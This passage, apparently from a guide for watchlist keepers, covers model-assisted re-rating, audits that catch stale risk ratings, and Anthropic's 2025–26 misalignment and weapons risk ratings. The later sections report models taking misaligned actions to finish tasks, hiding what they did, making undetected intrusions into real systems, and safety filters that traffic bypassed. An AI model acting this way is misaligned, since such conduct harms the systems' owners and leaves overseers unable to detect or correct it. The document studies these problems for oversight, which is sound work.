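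Murphy also tried a more formal method. A model judged how typical the evidence would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and Bayes' rule turned those judgments into a probability. The best version scored 65.7, worse than the 70.4 scored when the model revised the probability itself. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio did even worse, and the ratio often pointed in the wrong direction. A person should therefore check any likelihood ratio from a model before it affects a rating.

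Developers have released stronger models since these experiments. They may revise forecasts better, so a keeper should repeat the test with false ratings whenever the drafting model changes.

### A drafting procedure

The procedure below adapts blind re-rating to language models.

1. **Gather dated evidence.** A model searches for developments since the last examination and checks each assumption. It records every fact with its source, the date of the event and the date of publication. The search leaves out the watchlist's own past issues and articles that repeat their ratings.
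2. **Match evidence to entries.** A model assigns each item to the entries it affects and lists any that fit none, since they may call for a new entry.
3. **Rate without the old rating.** In a new session, the drafting model receives the claim, the old and new evidence, the state of each assumption and the conditions for a change. It doesn't receive the old rating or the old reasons. The keeper runs it several times and averages the results.
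4. **Compare old and new separately.** Another session, preferably with a different model, receives both ratings. It states whether the evidence since the last examination points up, down or neither way, names the dated item that explains any gap and proposes a reason code. If it can't name one, a person decides.
5. **Check a random sample.** People examine every entry whose level would change and a random sample of the rest, including unchanged ones. They write their own rating before they read the draft.

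Ye and colleagues used a good format for the first step. Their models dated each fact by when the evidence was from, not when they found it. They marked facts as "superseded" when later evidence had overtaken them, and noted when several articles came from one press release. But the researchers didn't compare this format with undated notes, so its benefit is unknown. Search tools' date filters are not enough to keep out information from after a cutoff. Murphy added several other safeguards, and an audit still flagged 1.5% of the remaining search results for containing such information. A watchlist also has the opposite problem, because an edited page can make old news look new.

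MIT's ten incidents are the nearest test of the second step. For the third, the evidence from Gemma and FutureSim supports hiding old answers but comes from different tasks. Averaging has more direct support, since Murphy found that it improved forecasts. Single runs can differ widely. On whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025, five runs averaged 57%, but one of them gave 28%. (The website didn't, so the lower forecast was better.)

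*Cross-Context Review* (2026) argues for the separate session in the fourth step. A model's first output can anchor everything that follows in the same session, and models tend to rate their own text above comparable text from other sources. None of these experiments tests the fifth step.

The entry should show who or what examined it and when, for example "model review 5 February; last examined by R. Sato, 21 January". Model reviews should count as light checks and should not change the expiry date until the keeper has evidence that they catch the same changes as thorough human reviews.

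### Full coverage and shared errors

A keeper with only four hours a month can still have a model examine every entry. Ye and colleagues paid $5.85 per forecast for GPT-5.5 without a notebook. At that price, 40 entries would cost $234 a month, or $702 with three runs each. The keeper can then spend the four hours on the random sample and the entries where the model proposes a new level.

The main danger is that one model can make the same mistake throughout the list. A person who misreads a test result gets one or two entries wrong, but a drafting model that takes a saturated test as proof that nothing has changed will leave every entry that relies on the test at "low". Running the model again won't help, because it is likely to repeat the mistake.

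Checking a random sample is a good way to find this kind of error, provided the sample includes unchanged entries. Suppose the model leaves 38 ratings unchanged and ten of them are wrong for the same reason. A random sample of eight of the 38 has a 94% chance of including at least one of the ten. If only four ratings are wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance of including at least one is 63%. The person checking still has to recognise the mistake, and is unlikely to if they rely on the same model's summary of the evidence, so they should read the original test results and incident reports.

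A second model from another developer can expose some shared errors, since different models have different faults. In Yang's experiment, the GPT and Claude models followed the false counts. The Gemini models mostly ignored them but found too few errors. A person should review any entry on which the two models disagree.

Replacing the drafting model can shift many ratings at once even if no risk has changed. For one issue of the watchlist, the keeper should run the old and new models on the same evidence and record any differences under the "method" code. MIT's plan to reclassify its whole database would address the same problem. A trend that mixed labels from the old and new models could appear to show a change in incidents when only the model had changed.

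## Checking a list for ratings nobody has re-examined

An auditor can run five tests for copied ratings, and the quickest takes a few minutes. The most convincing evidence comes from asking someone new to rate a sample of unchanged entries and to cite the evidence, with its date, behind any disagreement. The statistical tests that economists run on forecasts are less useful here because a rating that nobody touches for a year can pass them.

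| Test | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the changed ratings | Several issues | A keeper who copies the whole list | Partial copying, invented changes |
| Compare the text | Two issues | Reasons repeated word for word | Reworded copies |
| Measure delays | Several issues and a list of dated events | Ratings that changed late or never | The cause of the delay |
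| Rate a sample again | A new rater and about 20 minutes per entry | Ratings that no longer fit the evidence | Copied ratings that are still right |
| Test the series of revisions | Years of probabilities and, for one version, dozens of known outcomes | Raters who habitually move too little or too much | Ratings that never move |

### Counting the changes

On the invented 40-entry watchlist, the correct rating changes for about two entries a month. If entries change independently, the chance that none changes in a given month is 0.95^40, or 13%, so one month without changes is only weak evidence that the keeper copied the old ratings. The chance of three such months in a row is only 0.2%, and an auditor who finds them might conclude that the keeper copied the ratings.

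But entries don't change independently, because a major new model may be better at hacking, biology and automated research all at once. Several ratings can then change in the month it comes out, and if changes cluster in those months, the other months have fewer. Suppose a major release happens in a quarter of months, at random. The correct rating changes for 17% of entries in those months and 1% in the others, which still averages 5%. The chance of a quiet month is now 50%, and the chance of three in a row is 13%.

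The auditor should therefore look up which months had major releases. With these figures, a month with a major release has only a 0.06% chance of being quiet, so even one such quiet month is strong evidence of copying.

Counting rating changes works less well for catching a keeper who copies only part of the list. Someone who examines the same ten entries every month and copies the other 30 should change about six ratings a year, compared with 24 for someone who examines all 40. If changes were independent, the careful keeper's total would typically vary by about five, so six would be very suspicious. Because changes bunch together, the total varies by about 11, so a careful keeper could make only six changes in a year, especially if developers released few major models.

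The expected rate of change also has to come from a source other than the list's own history. If a keeper has copied most ratings forward for years, the list will show a low rate of change, and further copying will look normal. The British register's three score changes in 17 months are therefore a poor guide to how many there should have been.

### Comparing the text of two issues

Researchers who study company reports often measure repetition with *cosine similarity*. They count how often each word appears in the old text (*a*) and the new one (*b*), then calculate

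similarity = Σ*ab* ÷ (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

where each sum runs over all the words. Two texts with the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0.

Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020), in *Lazy Prices*, examined the quarterly and annual filings of US corporations from 1995 to 2014 and found that companies typically repeat what they most recently reported. Aikawa and Yoshida (2026), in *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality*, matched each sentence in the risk sections of 1,977 Japanese companies with its closest counterpart from the year before. Before a reform in 2019, the edits came to only 4.3% of the combined length of the two years' texts.

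When American companies did change their wording, it was often bad news. The changes that Cohen and colleagues measured predicted later earnings, major news announcements and the risk of bankruptcy, but share prices were slow to reflect the changes. This slow reaction may not be general. *Attentive Options Traders* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found it mainly in companies with traded options, and found no significant sign of it in the others.

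Repeated text in a watchlist may mean that the keeper didn't look, and looking is the only way the keeper learns about AI risks. Company managers, however, usually know how their business is doing whether or not they rewrite the report, so unchanged text can mean that they have nothing bad to add. This fits the finding that companies that kept their wording tended to do better than those that changed it.

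Some changes also matter much more than others. Cheng and colleagues found that after a company made many changes to its annual report, traders paid relatively more for options that protect against a large fall in its share price. The effect was much stronger when the changes added negative words. Among the companies that had changed their reports most, those whose protective options had become more expensive had the worst later returns. Traders apparently read the changes and picked out the important ones, so an auditor should use similarity scores to choose what to read.

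Similarity scores can badly mislead. In an entry of 100 different words, changing "filters on" to "filters off" leaves the similarity at 0.99, although it may be the most important change on the list. A language model can also reword an entire entry, which lowers the score, without anyone examining the evidence. It helps to list every number, date and named event in the new issue that was not in the old one. If a reworded entry has no new facts, the keeper should have to explain what the rater examined.

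An auditor who has only one issue of the watchlist can ask whether the reason given for a rating could appear in any entry, in any month. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) applied a similar standard to 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies, using a language model to classify the passages about AI. They classed a disclosure as substantive if it described a specific mechanism and concrete controls, systems or targets. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3% had substantive disclosures. Their example of boilerplate is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business".

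The 4.3% figure is strict because each report got the most common grade among its passages. A report with one detailed passage and three generic ones would count as boilerplate. For a watchlist, grading each entry separately is better.

### Measuring how late a rating changed

An auditor can also list dated events that should have changed a rating, then count the days until it changed. The best events are those that met a condition written into the entry. Suppose a public model completes 40 of the 50 hacking exercises on 3 March and the keeper raises the cyberattack rating on 28 April. The delay is 56 days, and the keeper can't easily argue that the result didn't matter, because the entry already listed it as a reason to raise the rating.

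The delay should be counted from when the keeper could have known about the event. Outsiders couldn't have known that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors until the company disclosed it in August 2026, so the delay for an outside watchlist starts then. Entries on cyberattacks have a clear starting date of 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

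If a keeper reviews every entry monthly and catches every change, the average delay is half a month. When each review has only some chance *c* of catching a change, the average is

delay = time between reviews × (1 ÷ *c* − ½)

The auditors with prefilled forms in Bonner and Majors' experiment caught 53% of changes. A keeper who caught the same share at each monthly review would notice a change 1.4 months late on average. A keeper who caught every change but reviewed the list only every 2.8 months would have the same average delay. A reader therefore can't tell careless reviews from rare ones by the average delay alone, though the dates on the entries may help.

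Ratings that never changed have no delay to average, so an audit can easily leave them out. Suppose ten events called for a new rating. Six ratings changed after an average of 20 days, and the other four still haven't changed after 200 days. The 20-day average makes the keeper look prompt because it excludes the four worst cases. The auditor should publish the number of unchanged ratings alongside the average delay.

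Someone who hasn't seen the recent issues should pick the events, using release dates and incident databases, and decide which ratings each event should have changed. If the auditor instead starts from the ratings that changed and looks for events that explain them, almost any keeper will look prompt.

### Asking someone new to rate unchanged entries

A new person can rate ten unchanged entries, without seeing the old ratings, in a little over three hours if each takes 20 minutes. If nobody has examined those entries for six months, there is a 95% chance that at least one is stale, compared with 40% after one month. The sample should therefore consist mostly of entries with the oldest examination dates, but include a few with recent dates in case those dates are false.

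Careful people disagree about ratings even when the ratings are up to date, as the two experts in the MIT pilot did. An auditor who ignores this will blame the person who maintains the list for ordinary differences of judgment.

Jaworski and Sutton checked their language model's labels for 474 passages against one person's. On categories of risk, the overlap between the two sets averaged 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. They suspect that the model often added valid labels that the person had missed. But no second person labelled the passages independently, so there is no baseline for how much two people would have disagreed.

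A watchlist's auditor can get a baseline by having the new rater also rate entries that someone has just examined thoroughly. Suppose the new rater chooses a different level for 7 of 20 old entries and 4 of 20 fresh ones. Ordinary disagreement is then about 20%. If every stale rating leads to a disagreement, the share of old entries that are stale is

(0.35 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 19%

This estimate is very rough. With 20 entries in each group, a gap of three disagreements could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a gap of that size, 15 percentage points, would take about 135 entries in each group, more than three times the number in the whole list.

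The date of the evidence is a better guide in such a small sample. If the new rater rates the indicator higher because of a test result published after the last examination, the old rating is stale. If the result was already public by the examination date, either the earlier rater missed it or the date is false. If both raters relied on the same evidence, they judged it differently.

An entry may be a copy even when the new rater agrees with the old rating, because a rating copied forward for one month has a 95% chance of being right. Both raters may also be wrong for the same reason, such as trusting the same saturated test.

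### Testing the series of revisions

Economists have long tested forecasts by checking whether one revision predicts the next. A rater who expects to raise a rating again next month already knows the reason for doing so and should raise it now. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of them, a revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction.

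One explanation is that forecasters dislike making large, rapid changes to their forecasts. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) studied about 1,200 forecast adjustments between 1978 and 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, in a pattern that fits this explanation.

A rater who is anchored on the old number produces the same pattern. Suppose the correct probability jumps from 10% to 20%, and at each review the rater moves the rating only 60% of the way to the correct value. The rating goes to 16%, then 18.4%, then about 19.4%, so each revision is 40% as large as the one before. If the correct probability moves unpredictably, the correlation between successive revisions will be 0.4.

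But this test doesn't catch carryover. A rating that never changes has no revisions to correlate, so the test can't flag it. A keeper who examines an entry properly twice a year and copies the old rating in the other months can also pass, because each revision reflects all the evidence to date and so doesn't help predict the next one.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a different test. They measure the uncertainty in a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared revisions. If a forecaster uses evidence properly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Someone who swings between 30% and 70% for months without getting closer to an answer has probably overreacted to the news.

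In their example, someone is waiting to see whether two coins both land heads. The probability starts at 25%. Half the time the first coin lands tails and the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty (0.25 × 0.75).

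This works because, for a revision from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A forecaster who uses evidence properly can't predict the direction of the average revision, so *q* equals *p* on average and the right-hand side averages zero.

Unfortunately, a frozen rating can also pass. Suppose a keeper gives many entries a 20% rating, never revises them, and 20% of the events happen. When an event happens, the rating jumps from 20% to 100%, a movement of 0.8², or 0.64. When it doesn't, the rating drops to zero, a movement of 0.04. The average is

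0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

The starting uncertainty is also 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8). Augenblick and Rabin point out that people who ignore evidence can pass because their revisions match those of someone who never received the evidence.

The table compares this keeper with one who reviews the same entries halfway through. The evidence at that point justifies raising a quarter of them to 50% and lowering the rest to 10%.

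| | Frozen at 20% | Reviewed halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement at the halfway point | 0 | 0.03 |
| Average movement at the outcome | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Total movement | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Both keepers pass, and both are *calibrated*, meaning that events happen as often as the ratings imply. Calibration alone therefore can't reveal carryover. The Brier scores differ, but we can tell that 0.32 is poor only by comparing it with a more careful rater's score on the same questions.

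Entries with deadlines are a partial exception, because a 20% rating for the year should have fallen to about 11% by July if the event hasn't happened. If the keeper hasn't updated the ratings since January, an auditor who tracks the entries still open in July will find that about half as many of those events happen by December as the ratings imply.

A single watchlist also has too few outcomes to test movement reliably. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when total movement is at least 3. A claim rated 8% has an expected movement of 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.07, so reaching 3 would take about 41 such claims with known outcomes. In their simulations, the test detected a moderate tendency to underreact only 25% of the time with 30 series of forecasts and 63% of the time with 100. A test of successive revisions, similar to Nordhaus's, detected it only 8% and 14% of the time.

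Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence. These errors can also cancel out, leaving a list with the right total movement. Revisions up or down from exactly 50% add nothing to the result, because 2*p* − 1 is then zero. In one simulation, rounding to the nearest ten points made correct forecasts appear to move 9% too much.

The test may be more useful for comparing raters. Augenblick and Rabin found that the forecasts of 3,408 people in the Good Judgment Project's tournament moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those who made more forecasts than average. If one rater's numbers swing far more than a colleague's on similar entries, the keeper can ask the first rater to explain the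 reversals.

### When steady drift is reasonable

Some forecasters argue that a good probability should move like a random walk, as likely to rise as to fall. On this view, a rating that goes from 20% to 18% to 17% shows that the rater is slow to update, because anyone could have predicted the next step.

The argument is wrong because the likely direction of the next revision doesn't determine its average size. A rating has to equal the average of the ratings the rater expects to give later, but a likely small fall can balance an unlikely large rise. The event with a 20% chance of happening during the year has a 98.2% chance of not happening in the first month, which would lower the rating to 18.5%, and a 1.8% chance of happening that month, which would raise it to 100%. The average is still 20%, although the rating will almost certainly fall.

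Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. An observer's probability that he will win should rise slightly each day he avoids one and fall sharply if he makes one.

Drift can also be reasonable without a deadline. Suppose a rater puts the chance that a model is hiding an ability at 60%, and the next test will give the right answer 75% of the time. There is a 55% chance that the test will point to hiding, which would raise the rating to 82%, and a 45% chance that it will point the other way, which would lower the rating to 33%. The rating is more likely to rise than fall, but the possible fall is larger, so the average is still 60%.

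This creates a problem when using Nordhaus's test on a watchlist of catastrophes. Over many entries, including those where the event happened, the rare jumps in the ratings balance the steady declines. If none of the catastrophes has happened, the auditor sees only the declines. Falls will then seem to predict further falls, and a keeper who correctly lowered the ratings as the remaining time shrank will look slow to update them.

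Steady drift is still some evidence that a rater updates too slowly, because slow raters produce it more often than good ones. If they produced it twice as often, an auditor who initially saw a 50% chance that the rater was slow should raise it to 67%. The auditor can learn more by subtracting the decline that the passage of time alone would cause. If the remaining drift follows one old piece of evidence, and nothing new explains the later steps, the rater probably took several months to make a change that should have taken one revision.

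Outcomes can also help show whether ratings are out of date. If a rater updates too slowly, later ratings will be more cautious than the evidence warrants, and events rated 80% likely will happen more than 80% of the time. Detecting this pattern requires a long record across many questions, which few watchlists have.

### How keepers could game a target

An organisation that worries about copied ratings might require 5% of ratings to change every month. On the 40-entry list, the keeper can meet this target without reading anything, by switching two borderline ratings between "low" and "moderate" each month.

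The movement test would barely detect this. Moving a rating from 8% to 12% and back adds 0.0032 to its total movement, and it would take 23 such round trips to double the movement expected from an 8% rating. Nordhaus's test is more likely to catch it, because a fall predictably follows each false rise, but a keeper can avoid this pattern by changing different entries each month and leaving the false changes in place.

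Companies' response to the Japanese reform suggests that people who have to improve their text may make it longer without making it more specific. Critics had complained that companies repeated generic risk descriptions from year to year, and in 2019 the regulator asked for specific ones that fitted each company's strategy. Aikawa and Yoshida found that edits rose from 4.3% to 7.8% of the combined text and that the typical risk section became about 63% longer. But specific details, such as names, places and quantities, fell from 5.5% to 4.9% of the meaningful words, and the share of boilerplate stayed at about 33%.

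The comparison with a watchlist is loose, because the regulator set no target for how much text should change. Some of the changes were also substantive, since the risk sections came to overlap more with the companies' descriptions of their strategies, and the pandemic gave companies new information to add. But on average the descriptions became slightly less specific, even though the amount of new text alone would have suggested that they had become much more specific.

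A target for the number of revisions could also weaken the link between frequent revision and accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues found that link among forecasters who received gift certificates for answering at least 25 questions but no money for revising or for being right. Those forecasters had little reason to revise unless they thought a new number was better. If a keeper's bonus depended on the number of revisions, a high number would no longer be a sign that the keeper was paying attention.

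If an organisation wants a target, it should set one for delay and have the auditor choose the events afterwards, so that the keeper can't prepare for only those events. A keeper could still try to meet the target by changing ratings after every news story, so the sample that a new person rates should also include entries whose ratings have changed.

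## Anthropic's published risk ratings, October 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic rated the risk of *misalignment* (its models acting against their developer's intentions) four times between October 2025 and August 2026. Each rating focused on a newer model, and only the last was at a different level. The company publishes long explanations with its ratings, so outsiders can compare the documents to see how much of each was new.

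| Published | Main models examined | Rating | Main reasons Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | The model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Tests found no evidence of dangerous goals, and the model resembled one that people had used widely without warning signs |
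| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | The model behaved better and monitoring had improved, but it was much more capable and worked more autonomously, and staff had found errors in the company's own processes |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low | Incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain |

### What changed from one rating to the next

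Anthropic (2025) published its October rating almost ten weeks after staff finished the draft for reviewers on 20 August, and relied largely on evidence up to that date. Bowman and colleagues focused on Opus 4 because it was the company's most capable model when they started writing, and discussed later models only briefly. Anthropic's internal reviewers and METR agreed with the rating but doubted some of the arguments behind it.

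In February, Anthropic ran new tests on Opus 4.6 but also relied on experience with the previous model. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* argued that people had used Opus 4.5 widely without seeing signs of dangerous goals, and that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to be very unlikely to have them. Anthropic warned that this argument works only if the older model is not dramatically less capable than the new one.

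With that warning, Anthropic had stated in February what the argument depended on. In April it checked whether that still held, which is how a written assumption should be used. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) said that Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than earlier models had been of their predecessors, so the company gave the argument less weight.

METR agreed with the February rating but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. The January intrusion, which Anthropic didn't find until August, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The intrusion doesn't contradict METR's remark, which was about public use, but neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when they judged the risk.

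The February report also changed after publication. METR reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. The rating stayed the same, so it doesn't identify the version, and a watchlist keeper who cites a report like this should record which one they read.

In April, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and said that monitoring had improved. But the model was also better at working around restrictions, and the company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. A watchlist that recorded only risk levels would not have shown that Anthropic thought the risk had risen.

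Anthropic also changed what it was rating. February's definition of the threat included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations, but April's excluded "honest mistakes". The April assessment also left out two of February's eight routes to harm, both involving use outside the company, because only selected customers had access to Mythos Preview. But it broadened the harm considered from "catastrophic" to "significantly harmful" outcomes. These changes could raise or lower a rating, so the two labels aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic's own comparison, "higher than for previous models", is more useful than comparing the labels.

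Both February reports and the April update state, in almost the same words, that the model's deception abilities aren't strong enough to invalidate the evidence. In April, Anthropic added new findings that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic had also tested the new model's ability to keep secrets and reason covertly, so the repeated sentence doesn't prove that it copied the old judgment.

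Anthropic corrected its April update three days after publishing it. Among other changes, the company clarified that its testers had attacked only one key part of a monitoring system. This meant the evidence was a little weaker than readers might have thought, but the rating stayed the same. Anthropic listed the correction in a dated changelog, which is good practice for a watchlist too.

The August report came out on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that almost all of the August report's 186 pages were meaningfully new. Anthropic had reorganised its argument into eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low.

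The higher rating was based on news that arrived after the coverage date of 15 July. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company disclosed its first three incidents on 30 July, and on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another from its own tests. If Anthropic had used only evidence available by 15 July, it would probably have published a "very low" rating two weeks after disclosing the incidents.

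Since August, Anthropic has repeated the rating for newer models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the company wrote that it "now" assessed the risk as low rather than very low, and gave the same reason as in August. Someone who read only that document might think the rating had just risen. In November, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) described the next alignment update as a "delta", a set of changes from an earlier assessment, and tentatively agreed that the risk was still low.

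### Raising a rating because of uncertainty

Anthropic raised the August rating even though it thought that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". This may look inconsistent, but a rating should also allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong:

risk = (1 − *q*) × risk if the argument is sound + *q* × risk if it is flawed

Here *q* is the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument is sound and 5% if it is flawed. If the company is 99% confident in the argument, the overall risk is about 0.15%. If its confidence falls to 90%, the overall risk rises to about 0.6%, four times as high, even though the argument itself is unchanged.

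The incidents were a good reason for lower confidence, because part of Anthropic's case was that it would notice if its models behaved very badly. As Mowshowitz points out, the company didn't notice three intrusions into real systems until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old transcripts. The incidents were new evidence about how well the company checks its models, so The Next Web overstated the distinction when it wrote that Anthropic had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence.

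One reasonable objection to changing only the overall rating is that readers can't tell which claim needs more work or what would justify a return to "very low". Anthropic had divided its argument into eight claims, so it could have lowered its confidence in the ones that the incidents undermined. Another objection is that a company could use general uncertainty to justify almost any rating.

Anthropic may also have counted some of the evidence twice. It attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two tendencies in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards, so earlier ratings should already have allowed for them. The models were also running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Still, the security failure was new information, and an intrusion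 into a real company's systems is stronger evidence than similar behaviour in a simulation.

Mowshowitz's strongest objection is that the argument never supported a rating of "very low". One of the eight claims puts the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment at "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He thinks the rating should be at least "low" and leans towards "medium".

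Anthropic was right to raise the rating, but a watchlist should explain such a change more precisely. An entry could read: "Low. The argument alone supports very low, but staff missed three intrusions. Return to very low if two thorough reviews find no other serious incidents that staff missed." The reason code should be "knowledge", because the incidents showed that earlier ratings were too confident, not that the risk had jumped in August. The keeper should then also restate the February and April ratings.

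### A weapons rating that relied on an unchecked assumption

Anthropic did restate an old rating in another part of the August report. In February, it had rated the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August, after discovering that its filters had been off for part of its traffic, the company changed the February rating to "low", the same as its August rating.

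The February report shows how a developer can test a safeguard thoroughly and still miss such a gap. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways around its filters and had other testers attack the filters, but those tests measure only how well the filters work on the requests that reach them, not whether all requests do.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but 1% of all requests bypass it. About 2% of dangerous requests get through. If engineers improve the filter to stop 99.9%, about 1.1% still get through, almost all of them through the bypass. More testing of the filter would make the rating look better supported but would not fix the bypass.

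The keeper of a watchlist should therefore split "filters are on" into two assumptions, that the filters work and that they cover all the relevant traffic. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's main worry was that this gap made similar gaps more likely. The keeper should draw the same inference about other entries that rely on the same developer's assurances. If one safeguard turns out to be missing, every rating that assumes full coverage needs a review, even if no one has found a problem with it.

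### Automated research after the tests saturated

It is unclear whether Anthropic's risk rating for automated research and development rose between February and August or whether the company was using "low" loosely. The February report rated the risk "very low" in its table but described all four risks as "low" in its summary. The August rating was "low", with less confidence than before. The September system card then said that Anthropic "continue[d]" to assess the risk as low.

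This ambiguity makes it hard to say how often the ratings change. If only the misalignment rating counts as changed, then one of four ratings changed in six months, which is roughly the 5% a month assumed for the invented watchlist. Counting the weapons rating as well raises the monthly chance that a rating changes to about 11%, and counting automated research too raises it to 21%. The changes weren't independent, but a keeper who assumes 5% for every AI watchlist may be too optimistic.

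METR was much more critical of this rating than of the misalignment rating. In May 2026, it published an original and an updated review of the February section, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report (METR, 2026). Even in the updated review, METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It found significant problems with the analytical rigour of the overall argument, in addition to the saturated tests and the small staff survey.

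Opus 4.6 could have posed a very low risk even if Anthropic's argument for that rating was weak. But a watchlist keeper should code an unsupported "very low" as "can't tell" until someone produces better evidence. METR recommended that readers use its original review, which assessed the report as METR had first received it. A keeper who replaces an old argument with a better one should keep the old version available, so readers can see what the rating was based on when people were using it.

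In February, Anthropic said it hoped to develop new methods as its existing tests saturated. By August it had CoBench, a test with more room to measure progress, which measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

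This is a better indicator than a saturated test because the score can still rise and readers can compare it with the 85% figure. But Anthropic chose the figure and the problems, and the exclusion makes Mythos Preview look weaker than it would on the full set. There is also no reported score for Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell how much the ability has grown since February.

According to Axios, Anthropic said it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports" because its most concrete tests no longer captured gains in ability. Lower confidence doesn't always call for a higher rating, but here the missing information was mostly about how capable the models had become. An entry such as "low, possibly moderate" would have been more informative than "low" alone.

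A model can also be rated low risk even if it has crossed the capability threshold. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI automating the research, as a possible early warning. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

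These conclusions are compatible. An early-warning threshold is useful only if it is crossed before the danger arrives, so the risk can still be low at that point. METR and Anthropic disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. According to Mowshowitz, METR had recently estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as 3. He objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold.

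An estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, but the range extends well above it. A watchlist keeper could record the estimate, the range, the threshold and a probability that the model has crossed it, because a yes-or-no answer would not show how close the result is. Anthropic reworded this threshold between February and August, so the keeper should also note which version the entry uses.

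### What one company's ratings can't show

In February 2026, Anthropic said its risk reports would estimate both the risk its models add to the risks from other developers' models and the risk if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. Neither estimate measures the actual risk from AI, because other developers have different models and may have weaker safeguards. If Anthropic improves its practices while another company becomes careless, Anthropic's ratings could fall while the total risk rises.

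The reports don't cover every danger either. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its core threats in August, even though incidents in cybersecurity tests led it to raise its misalignment rating. Devlin therefore can't simply copy that rating into the entry on AI-run cyberattacks.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since high ratings could make it harder to justify releasing its models. Outside reviews help, but their strength varies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's publication review. For the November review of automated research, METR had extensive non-public data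 and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

The outside reviews of the August report's ratings came out 67 days later for misalignment and 83 days later for automated research. By then, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1. A watchlist keeper can use such reviews to check whether a past rating was sound, but can't wait for them before deciding whether it still applies to the newest model.

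The series is also too short to show how accurate Anthropic's ratings are. It has only four misalignment ratings, the reports' summary tables don't give probabilities for the levels, and a year without a catastrophe would be consistent with "very low", "low" or even "medium". The reports are more useful for checking whether a developer updates its reasons than whether its judgments are right.

OpenAI's announcement that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra is a useful comparison because it also came from uncertainty. OpenAI's framework defines "critical", so outsiders knew roughly what the company was worried about. They could also see a consequence, because Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release.

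Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" had no such visible consequence. Axios reported that the company wasn't broadly slowing development. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, but it said the model was one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to release, so readers can't tell from that decision how seriously it took the higher rating. A watchlist can avoid this problem by stating what each level means and what to do when an entry reaches it, such as commissioning a new test at "moderate" or delaying a release at "high".
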